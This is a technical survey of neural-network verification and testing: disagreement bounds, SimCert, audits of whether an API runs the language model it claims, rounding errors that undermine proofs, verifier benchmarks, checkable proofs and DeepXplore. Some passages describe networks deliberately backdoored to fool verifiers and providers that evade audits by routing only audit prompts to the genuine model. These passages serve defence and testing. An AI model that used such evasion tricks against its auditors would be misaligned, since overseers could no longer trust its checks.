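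### Bounding how often two models disagree

Suppose two models agree on all of 10,000 inputs drawn at random. If the true disagreement rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is 0.03%. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws. The same calculation limits the certified radius in randomized smoothing when all noisy copies agree.

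The small networks f and g disagree on about 2.4% of the square in which both coordinates lie between 0 and 2. None of the nine grid points tested at the start fell in this region. A sample of 100 uniform random points would miss it about 9% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would almost never miss it. If the networks disagreed on 24 of the 1,000 points, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 3.4%.

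The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters or inputs, so the method works for any model that people can run. But the bound applies only to the distribution from which the inputs were sampled. For example, f and g agree on every input with x2 above 0.4, so a sample of such inputs will show no disagreement, however large it is, even though the networks disagree on every input with x1 between 1.5 and 2 and x2 between 0.31 and 0.37. Both results are compatible with the 2.4% disagreement measured on the whole square.

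An adversary chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. A disagreement rate of 0.03% leaves 300 disagreements in every million requests, and an attacker needs to find only one, which they can then repeat. Gradient attacks are designed to find such inputs quickly. Smoothing avoids this problem because whoever issues the certificate generates the noise and so knows its distribution exactly, which lets the theorem cover every shift of the input up to the radius. No similar theorem connects a disagreement rate on recorded data with the worst case.

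The draws must also be independent. Ten thousand frames from one car journey show much the same road and weather, so they contain far less information than 10,000 frames from separate journeys. If engineers test many compressed models and keep one with no disagreements, its bound must account for the number tested. With 20 models that each disagree on 0.03% of inputs, at least one will probably show no disagreements on 10,000 independent inputs by luck.

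### SimCert and the share of a region

A compressed network's output may differ too much from the original's on a small share of inputs. A worst-case check rejects the compressed network whether that share is 0.5% of the input region or 10%. SimCert, a tool by Li and colleagues, instead tries to show that the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the region, measured by volume. The paper calls γ a confidence level, but it doesn't measure sampling error, because SimCert draws no samples.

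SimCert first bounds the difference between the two networks layer by layer, as in differential verification. This gives lower and upper bounds on the difference that are linear functions of the inputs. SimCert then treats the inputs as independent random variables, for example uniform over the region, and calculates how often these bounds can fall below −ε or rise above ε.

In the square of radius 0.5 around (1, 1), g − f lies between 0 and 0.1·x1, so a worst-case proof needs ε = 0.15. For ε = 0.12, the upper bound 0.1·x1 stays within the limit when x1 is at most 1.2, which is 70% of the square. The difference itself stays within the limit on 78% of the square, because it is often smaller than 0.1·x1.

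With many inputs, this share is hard to calculate exactly, so SimCert uses an inequality that limits how often a sum of random quantities is far from its average. An earlier framework, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of each quantity. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance and usually gives a better bound when the difference between the networks varies little. In our example, Bernstein's inequality proves a share of at least 16% and Hoeffding's at least 8%, both far below the 70% found directly. The inequalities are more useful when many inputs contribute, because high and low contributions then tend to cancel.

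Li and colleagues tested pruned CIFAR-10 networks with five layers of 2,048 neurons each. Thirty randomly chosen pixels could vary, and γ was 99.99%. The table shows the largest radius that each method certified.

| Pruned | ε | Worst case | Hoeffding | Bernstein (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
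| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Leaving out 0.01% of the region increased the certified radius by 9% to 20%. The radius doesn't fall steadily with heavier pruning because ε also rises from row to row. On a three-layer MNIST network where 15 pixels could vary, SimCert's radius was 53% larger than PROVEN's at the same γ (0.032 versus 0.021).

Whether the larger radius justifies the weaker guarantee depends on the use. Images in practice don't vary by uniform noise on 30 pixels, so a guarantee for 99.99% of the region may not hold for 99.99% of the images a network receives. The excluded 0.01% can also contain arbitrarily large differences, and an attacker could deliberately choose inputs from it.

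### Testing whether two services run the same language model

Most people use language models through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests to a provider's servers. The provider can save money by rounding the model's weights or by answering with a cheaper model, and customers see only the text. Language models usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt. Detecting a change therefore requires comparing distributions rather than single answers.

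Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. They collect answers from the API and from a reference copy of the model, and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They then calculate

distance = matches within the reference + matches within the API − 2 × matches between them

where each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose that a model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, and that the API answers "yes" only 60% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two API answers with probability 0.52 and one of each with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18, while two identical distributions would have a distance of 0. Small samples give a nonzero value even for identical models, so the researchers simulate how large it becomes by chance and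 report a difference only if the measured value is unusually large.

The test compares each position separately, so it can miss differences between models. If one model answers "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and another answers "A B" or "B A" with equal probability, the distance is 0 although the two never give the same answer. Still, the simple count worked better on small samples than methods without this weakness. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, its median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% across a range of altered models. Rounding from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers was much harder to detect than coarser rounding.

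Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models through one of nine providers in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints failed, even though both 32-bit and 16-bit versions were accepted as faithful. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was.

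Unlike an equivalence proof, the test starts by assuming that the models are equal and looks for evidence against this, so a pass may only mean that the sample was too small. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models and found, for example, that one reseller's GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official service on two question sets. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify faithful service.

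A dishonest provider can also try to recognise an audit by its repeated prompts and send only those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses ordinary user questions and requests only one answer to each. The auditor generates many answers to the same question on a local copy of the genuine model, then scores these and the API's answer by how likely their tokens are under the local model. If the API's answer scores higher than 30 of 100 local answers, its rank is 0.30. When the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the paper's experiments, this test had higher power than Gao and colleagues' test for the same number of API requests.

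Honest providers can also alter the distribution of answers. They may add their own instructions, penalise repetition or change the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. Even identical weights can produce slightly different results on different hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated both tests to tolerate such variation. The recalibrated tests had no power to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. The company adapted the tests itself and ran this comparison on answers of at most 30 tokens.

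Its own method assumes that honest settings shift all answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. It finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely under the claimed model. The provider fails if the count exceeds a threshold set using 16 to 19 honest configurations. On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests and a 10% substitution rate, the method's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. But it completely missed one older Qwen model served from the developer's own platform under default settings, and raising the substitution rate to 25% increased the power only to 0.07.

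### Certificates for language models

Several recent papers offer guarantees about what a language model does, rather than which model is running. *CluCERT* (2025) extends smoothing to text classification. It guarantees that the predicted class stays the same if an attacker replaces up to d words with any others. It compares sentences position by position, so the guarantee doesn't cover rewordings that insert or remove words. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and not to freely written answers.

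*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's free-text answer is harmful, but only for one prompt at a time. Plain sampling works poorly if harm is very rare. If the true probability were one in a million, 10,000 sampled answers would contain no harmful one 99% of the time, and the resulting upper bound of 0.03% would be 300 times too high. The method instead treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, and uses the model's internal activity to search first the branches where harm is more likely. This can give a useful lower bound even when harm is extremely rare. A lower bound proves that the model is at least that dangerous on the prompt, so it can support a decision to withhold the model but cannot show that the model is safe.

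Other guarantees concern accidental changes to a prompt. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) measures how far a model's answers are from a decision boundary when the prompt varies at random. It then uses Hoeffding's and Chebyshev's inequalities to bound how often the answer can change, for single examples and for a population. The method could certify unmodified models only to a limited extent. Reducing the systematic shift that the variations cause raised the share of certified examples, but the paper still describes its guarantees as conservative. Like a disagreement rate, they allow some variants of a prompt to fail, and they don't cover variants chosen by an attacker.

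## Checking that a verdict holds for the deployed model

Sampling methods run the deployed model, so their results include any numerical effects of its hardware and software. A verifier usually analyses a mathematical description of the network that assumes exact arithmetic. A "proved" verdict can be wrong if the verifier has a bug or its own rounding pushes a bound too high. The verdict may also not hold for the deployed network, which can compute something slightly different from the network in the proof.

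### How rounding changes an answer

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format, known as double precision, keeps about 16 decimal digits. Around 10^16 it can represent only even whole numbers, so 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16. The order of a calculation then affects its result:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

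Every neuron adds up a list of products, and the software library determines the order of addition. That order can depend on the processor, the library version and the number of inputs the network processes at once.

Many networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, whose limited precision of about seven significant digits causes the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.375 + 2^-25 (about 0.37500003), the exact value of the small network f is 2·x2 − 0.75 = 2^-24 (about 0.00000006), so the answer is A. In 32-bit arithmetic, x1 + x2 rounds to 1.375 and x1 − x2 rounds to 0.625, so the computed value is 1.375 − 0.625 − 0.75 = 0 and the answer is B.

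This input lies on the edge of the square of radius 0.625 − 2^-25 around (1, 1). In exact arithmetic, f is locally robust with that radius, so a verifier can correctly prove the property. The 32-bit version of f still violates it.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the network. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce, including outputs that differ from run to run.

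Rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up guarantees that a verifier's bounds contain the exact result. The bounds may still exclude the deployed network's output if the network performs the operations in a different order. For example, suppose the network computes (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 in double precision. The computer rounds the sum to 10^16 and returns 0, although the exact answer is 1. If the verifier uses the same order, its first step gives the interval [10^16, 10^16 + 2] and its second gives [0, 2], which contains both values. If the verifier instead computes (10^16 − 10^16) + 1, no step needs rounding and the interval is [1, 1], which excludes the network's output of 0.

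The paper proves that such cases exist for interval arithmetic whenever the deployment allows every order of addition. DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval arithmetic on these simple sums, so they have the same weakness. A separate proof covers zonotopes. If the order is fixed and known, a verifier can follow it and get valid bounds. Otherwise it would need to find the order that gives the lowest result, which the researchers suspect is NP-hard.

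Researchers tested verifiers using an MNIST classifier that labelled 98.11% of test images correctly. They added hidden parts that changed the classifier's answers when it ran at a particular precision or added numbers in a particular order. In an environment that triggered the hidden part, accuracy fell to 0.11%. The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono and three versions of β-CROWN. Each of these ten configurations had to verify 100 images.

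All ten verifier configurations missed the change of precision. They were also tested on three networks that depended on the order of addition. All ten handled the easiest network correctly, six failed on the second, and all ten failed on the hardest. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the second network to luck, since nothing in those methods guarantees them.

These networks were built to deceive, and an attacker would need control of the weights and some knowledge of the deployment. The hardest network behaved normally in all eight environments that the researchers tried, so its failure depends on an order of operations that could occur but did not occur in those tests. The experiment shows that a proof cannot be relied on when the supplier of the network is untrusted, but not how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly trained network.

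### Rounding in honestly trained networks

Murray studied this question with a Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked correctness proof. This largely rules out bugs and rounding in the certifier, so the main remaining source of error is rounding in the network itself. For each of three image classifiers running on 32-bit numbers, he found 30 pairs of inputs that contradicted a certificate. The certified radii were between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, far too small to matter. At commonly used radii, his search found no contradictions among the test images.

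He then altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled near the output, which multiplied the rounding errors by about a million. The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and a search found false certificates for 24 of them at the standard radius. For a CIFAR-10 network altered the same way, the search found 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

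Rounding is therefore a small risk for these ordinary 32-bit networks, but a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish them from the altered networks.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Rounding can make a network's output jump between two inputs that are almost equal, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant K of the exact network and adds a separate limit on the rounding error. If rounding never moves a margin by more than E at the chosen input or anywhere within distance r of it, the condition becomes

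computed margin − K·r − 2E > 0

The error counts twice because rounding affects the outputs at both the chosen input and the nearby one. For f at (1, 1), with an ℓ2 constant of 2 and a computed margin of 1.25, the condition proves stability for every radius below 0.625 − E. The limit on E holds for any order of addition, which answers part of the objection in *No Soundness in the Real World*, but the limit doesn't cover special hardware routines that depart from standard floating-point rules.

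Fewer images pass as a result. The table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks. The "measured" column uses an additional 64-bit run of the network to get a tighter limit on the error. GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Murray: exact arithmetic | Murray: with rounding | Murray: with rounding, measured | GPUPoly: exact arithmetic | GPUPoly: with rounding |
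|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The two tools certify different regions, so they are best compared by how much each loses when it accounts for rounding. GPUPoly loses more on every dataset, even though Murray modified it to undercount the rounding in its favour. In its original 32-bit form, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five datasets. Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after an initial calculation that took at most 91 seconds for each of these networks. GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a GPU.

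The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large compared with the certified radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. The 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same architecture, loses less than one percentage point. The number format matters even more, since both tools keep all their certificates with 64-bit numbers but can't certify anything with 16-bit numbers.

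Other tools encode the floating-point operations directly, but they work only on small networks. According to Murray, FMIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, has been evaluated only on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. Another approach translates the network into C and runs a general program verifier on the code. The benchmark for this approach includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, but the program verifiers solve few of its problems. Quantised networks that use fixed-point numbers are another option, because their rounding error has a known limit.

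### When identical copies give different answers

Servers that run large models usually process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many requests arrive at the time. Changing the batch size can change the order in which the library adds numbers. In one test from *No Soundness in the Real World*, a constructed network had an accuracy of 0.11% when a GPU processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. The weights and the library were the same in both runs.

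That small network was designed to magnify the effect. In an ordinary model, a change of order would probably affect only the last digits of the scores, but even this can change a language model's answer. Suppose two possible next tokens score 7.100001 and 7.100000. If a different batch size lowers the first score by 0.000002, the second token wins, even when the model always chooses the highest-scoring token. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may be completely different.

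A claim that two copies of a model are identical therefore has to specify what is identical. Comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) can show that two weight files match, but not that the outputs will match, since even a single copy can give two answers to the same prompt. Outputs can also differ without any batching. At the input from the rounding example, the 32-bit version of the small network f answers B and the 64-bit version answers A, so the two are not top-1 equivalent despite having the same weights.

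ε-equivalence tolerates rounding better. If the exact networks differ by at most ε, and rounding moves their outputs by at most E_f and E_g, the deployed networks differ by at most

ε + E_f + E_g

Adding rounding errors of a millionth to an ε of 0.15 makes a negligible difference. But if someone claims that ε is 0, rounding alone can make the claim false.

No practical method gives a useful bound on E_f for a large model. Engineers can instead run the reference model with the batch sizes and hardware they expect in service, and use the variation in its outputs as a baseline. If a second copy differs from the reference by no more than this baseline, the comparison provides no evidence that the model has changed. A larger difference deserves investigation, though it may come from a setting that the baseline did not include.

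### Testing the verifier

When replaying a counterexample, one should recompute the network's output rather than rely on the one the verifier reports. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some tools' reported outputs were missing or differed from those of ONNX Runtime, the program the organisers used to run the networks, so they discarded all the reported outputs and recomputed them.

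For 2026 the competition organisers fixed the versions of ONNX Runtime and Python and ran every replay on a CPU. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle borderline cases, because ONNX Runtime also rounds. Outside a competition, replays should run on the deployed software, at each batch size in use. If a counterexample fails to replay, another input nearby may still violate the property, so the property remains unproven.

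"Proved" verdicts need other checks. One method that takes little compute is to run the network on sample inputs and confirm that every neuron stays within the bounds that the verifier computed. For inputs in the square of radius 0.5 around (1, 1), a faulty verifier might report that x1 − x2 never exceeds 0.5. A run at (1.5, 0.5) gives 1 and exposes the error. The tool ACT includes a check of this kind.

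Comparing verifiers can also reveal bugs, but only if one of them finds a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou reported proving every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. No other tool could refute any of them, partly because the proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share software or assumptions. For example, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use the commercial solver Gurobi. All ten configurations in *No Soundness in the Real World* missed the same change of precision, so comparing their results would not have exposed it.

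In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) test verifiers on problems with known answers. They plant a counterexample by choosing an input close to a training example and training the network to misclassify it. They also train the network to resist attacks everywhere else nearby, so that a gradient attack is unlikely to find the planted input. They then discard every case in which a stronger attack finds a counterexample or the network classifies the planted input correctly. A verifier that reports "proved" on any remaining case has a bug. The benchmark also contains ordinary instances, so a developer cannot assume that every property is false.

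The collection has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples. It covers fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with three kinds of activation function. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in three of the most established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A verifier that passes the test may still have bugs that appear only with other layer types or settings. A pass also applies only to the tested version, and the competition tools change every year.

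### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. The proof-producing version of Marabou records a tree of case splits. For each final case, it stores multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

For f on the square of radius 0.5, the earlier split on the second neuron gives two final cases. A counterexample would need f ≤ 0.

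- If the second neuron is off, f ≤ 0 means that x1 + x2 ≤ 0.75. Adding x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5 gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1, which is a contradiction.
- If it is on, f ≤ 0 means that 2·x2 ≤ 0.75. Multiplying x2 ≥ 0.5 by 2 gives 2·x2 ≥ 1, which is again a contradiction.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and repeats the arithmetic. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers, so a bug in that search cannot make a false property pass.

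Larger proofs also contain many intermediate results, such as a tighter range for one neuron, and each needs its own multipliers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes the results that the final contradictions don't need. The method traces which results each contradiction uses, then drops those whose removal still leaves a contradiction. The table shows averages per query before and after this reduction. A step is one stored list of multipliers.

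| Benchmark | Proof steps | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 8 s | 266 s → 295 s |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 s → 3 s | 87 s → 93 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 6 s → 1 s | 14.7 s → 14.9 s |
| MNIST (CORA benchmark) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | 1,278 s → 1,583 s |

Before the reduction, checking an MNIST proof took longer than finding it. Memory was a greater obstacle on ACAS Xu, where 57 of 180 queries exceeded 16 gigabytes. With a simpler version of the method, none did, and the number solved rose from 123 to 151. The other 29 reached the five-hour time limit. The best tools in the 2026 competition, which did not have to produce proofs, took less than two minutes per ACAS Xu instance.

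Proof production is slow partly because the verifier has to switch off optimisations that its proof format can't express. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving the property for a smaller network and separately proving that this network's possible outputs include those of the original. The method shrinks the original network by removing neurons with similar ranges and replacing their contributions with an interval.

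Removing the second neuron of f in this way would replace it with the interval [0, 1]. The lower bound on f would then be −0.75, which is too low, so the method would have to restore the neuron. The method also saves work by producing a proof only after a fast verifier has returned "proved". The 2025 paper describes the method but does not evaluate it.

A checked proof removes most of the need to trust the verifier, but it applies only to the network described in the query. If that description assumes exact arithmetic, the proven property may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its results.

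### Reading a verification report

Someone who receives a verification report can check it in this order:

1. Read the query itself. Confirm the region, the scale of the radius and the output condition, and make sure that at least one input satisfies the input limits.
2. Compare the checksum of the verified file with that of the deployed one. If someone converted, quantised or retrained the model afterwards, ask for a new verification or an equivalence proof.
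3. Count the "proved", "violated" and "unknown" verdicts separately. Check that "proved" means a proof and not an unsuccessful search for counterexamples.
4. Replay every counterexample in the deployed software, with the same preprocessing, number format and batch sizes.
5. Find out whether the proof allows for rounding. If it doesn't, run some inputs in both the deployed format and 64-bit arithmetic, and compare the differences with the smallest proved margin. This gives an estimate of the risk, not a guarantee.
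6. Ask for a machine-checkable proof. If there is none, run a second verifier that shares little code with the first, and ask how the exact version used performed on SoundnessBench.
7. Record the hardware, library versions and settings, and repeat steps 4 and 5 whenever one of them changes.

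## Generating inputs on which models disagree

Testers check ordinary software by running it and comparing its output with the correct one. The source of the correct output, such as a specification or a list of expected results, is the *test oracle*. Image classifiers seldom have one. As Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) explain in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, the number of possible inputs is practically infinite, so nobody can write down the right answer for each. Testers call this the oracle problem.

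People can label inputs by hand, but this is slow, and some inputs are hard even for experts. For example, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepXplore* that a security professional often can't tell whether a file is malware without running it, and running every file in an isolated environment takes a lot of computing time. The oracle problem also affects the code that trains a network. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) note in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that faults in this code are hard to detect because nobody knows the right weights in advance.

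### Comparing implementations

Differential testing makes up for the missing oracle by comparing programs that do the same job. William McKeeman described the method for ordinary software in 1998. Testers have since used it on C compilers, Java virtual machines, PDF viewers, space flight software and programs that check websites' security certificates. Suppose two C compilers translate the same program and the translations print different numbers. If the language standard allows only one result, at least one compiler has a bug, and the tester learns this without working out the correct number.

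Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. If one driving model steers left and the others steer right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong. A similar method, metamorphic testing, compares one model's answers on different inputs whose correct answers are related. Ahuja and colleagues show a publicly available classifier that recognises a white shark but labels the mirror image a washbasin. Local robustness is also a comparison of this kind, with small changes to the input instead of a reflection.

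Accurate models agree on most ordinary inputs. For example, two MNIST classifiers with accuracies of 99.04% and 98.67% can disagree on at most 2.29% of the test images, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. Running the models on more unlabelled images will reveal more disagreements, but only of the kinds that occur in those images, so a tester who wants other kinds has to construct the inputs.

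### The DeepXplore algorithm

DeepXplore constructs them by changing existing inputs, called seeds, which need no labels. It is a white-box method, meaning that it needs access to the models' weights. It works as follows:

1. Take a seed that all the models assign to the same class c.
2. Pick one model j at random. The aim is to make this model change its answer while the others keep theirs.
3. Compute the objective below and its gradient.
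4. Adjust the gradient so that the changed input stays realistic, then move the input a short distance in that direction.
5. If the models now disagree, save the input. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The objective is

(sum of F_k(x) over all models k other than j) − λ1·F_j(x) + λ2·n(x)

Here F_k(x) is model k's confidence in class c, and n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated so far. The first two terms produce the disagreement. A larger λ1 puts more weight on lowering model j's confidence and less on preserving the confidence of the others. The last term is meant to produce varied tests, since a search for disagreements alone might return many versions of the same error.

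The adjustment in step 4 depends on the type of data. For images, Pei and colleagues used three rules:

- Change every pixel by the same amount, which imitates brighter or darker light.
- Change only the pixels inside one small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the camera.
- Darken several tiny patches, which imitates dirt on the lens.

For Android apps, the search may only add entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's components and permissions. It can't remove entries or change the code, so the app keeps its functions.

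An ordinary attack on one model changes the seed input very little, so that the seed's label still applies. DeepXplore can make visible changes because it compares the models' outputs with each other on the new input. In one example from the paper, a driving model correctly steers left on a road image but steers right, into the guardrail, on a darker version of the same image.

### One step on the running example

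At (1.5, 0.5), f = 0.25 and g = 0.40, so both networks answer A. Suppose the aim is to make f change its answer. We use the scores directly instead of the confidences, set λ1 = 2 and leave out the neuron term. The objective is then g − 2f. Both hidden neurons are on in each network near this point, so

f = 2·x2 − 0.75

g = 0.1·x1 + 2·x2 − 0.75

g − 2f = 0.1·x1 − 2·x2 + 0.75

The gradient is (0.1, −2). Moving the input by 0.065 times the gradient gives

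(1.5 + 0.0065, 0.5 − 0.13) = (1.5065, 0.37)

where f is −0.01 and g is about 0.14. f now answers B and g still answers A, so one step has produced a disagreement.

The extra weight on f moves the input towards the decision boundary. Maximising g − f without that weight would not have worked here. Since g − f = 0.1·x1, its gradient is (0.1, 0), so the search would move to the right indefinitely and increase the difference, while x2 stayed at 0.5 and f stayed at 0.25. Both networks would still output A, because they disagree only when a decision boundary lies between their scores, however large the difference.

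The length of the step also matters. Steps of 0.0625 to 0.100 times the gradient land in the strip where the networks disagree. A step of 0.13 times the gradient jumps over the strip to a point where f = −0.27 and g = −0.12, so both networks output B, and continuing from there only lowers both scores. In tests on ImageNet, Pei and colleagues found the first disagreement after an average of 9.3 seconds with very short steps, 1.06 seconds with the best length they tried and 6.66 seconds with longer ones.

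A plain gradient attack on f would have worked just as well here. It ignores g and moves straight down, and the same step takes it to (1.5, 0.37), where the networks also disagree. The g term matters when an attack that changes one model's answer tends to change the other's too. A fair test of a method like DeepXplore should therefore include a simple baseline that attacks one model and checks whether the others' answers also change.

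### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 models, three for each of five datasets, on a laptop with a graphics card. For each model they started from 2,000 randomly chosen seeds. The table shows the lowest and highest counts among the three models, and the average time to the first disagreement at the best step size.

| Dataset | Models | Disagreements found | Time to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
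| MNIST | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 827 to 1,968 | 0.19 s |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969 to 1,996 | 1.06 s |
| Driving images | three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720 to 1,930 | 0.50 s |
| PDF malware | three fully connected networks | 789 to 1,253 | 0.16 s |
| Android malware | three fully connected networks | 2,000 | 7.65 s |

The paper counts all of these as erroneous behaviours, on the assumption that a disagreement means that some model is wrong.

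DeepXplore also used the generated inputs for retraining. It added 100 of them to the MNIST training set, labelled each by majority vote of the three models, and trained for five more rounds. This improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images. In another experiment, 30% of the nines in a training set were deliberately labelled as ones. DeepXplore generated inputs that a network trained on the clean data classified as 9 and a network trained on the altered data classified as 1. Searching for the training images most similar to these inputs identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

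These 2017 experiments showed that a search could quickly find disagreements between image classifiers of realistic size. They don't show how much the joint objective contributed, because the paper doesn't report how many disagreements a plain attack on one model would have found from the same seeds. It compares DeepXplore with random images and adversarial attacks by the share of neurons each activates and by the gains from retraining.

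### Neuron coverage and its critics

*Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Pei and colleagues modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is not very useful for neural networks because almost any input runs all the code. Ten random inputs ran every line in all 15 models but never activated more than 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

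DeepXplore argues that different neurons detect different features, so activating more of them exercises more of what the network has learned. In LeNet-5, two images of the same digit shared about 74 of the roughly 84 neurons active for each image, while two images of different digits shared only 46. DeepXplore's tests activated on average 34.4% more neurons than randomly chosen images and 33.2% more than adversarial ones.

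Neuron coverage can reach 100% before testing finds a disagreement. In the running example, the input (1.5, 0.5) activates both hidden neurons in f and in g, so with a threshold of 0, this one test gives 100% coverage. The networks agree on that input. They disagree at (1, 0.35), but this input activates the same neurons, so testing it would not increase coverage.

The most extensive evidence against neuron coverage as a guide comes from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to two standard gradient attacks that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer, and so raises coverage. By varying the strength of this term, they generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight models. They then measured whether suites with higher coverage were better in three respects:

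| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of successful attacks | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural appearance of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over the predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Increasing neuron coverage therefore tended to make the tests worse. The study measured correlation, and it concludes only that neuron coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, not that it is useless. It also measured fault finding by the success of attacks on a single model, so it is strong evidence against coverage as a way of finding misclassifications but weaker evidence about its value for finding disagreements between models.

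Smaller studies had already raised doubts about neuron coverage. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1 with just two inputs, because most of its neurons are active for most images, and they kept finding disagreements afterwards. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper from 2019, argues that coverage-guided tools probably find faults because they search for adversarial inputs, and that their high coverage is incidental. This fits the worked example, where the search found a disagreement without a neuron term.

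In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) give a reason why the analogy with code fails. A test can reveal a bug in a program only by executing the particular lines that contain it, whereas a network's answer depends on computations spread over all its neurons, and a single neuron usually has little influence. They recommend choosing inputs on which the model is uncertain, since misclassifications are most common near decision boundaries. Measures of uncertainty correlated with misclassification at about 0.4 on real images, and at about 0.6 when the set also included adversarial ones. The model's confidence in its top prediction was among the best of these measures, and it requires no extra computation.

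Low confidence also helps find inputs on which similar models disagree. On the square from 0 to 2, f and g disagree only where f's confidence is at most 0.55. A tester with a large pool of inputs could sort them by f's confidence and run g first on those where f is least confident. This would miss disagreements between less similar models when both are confident.

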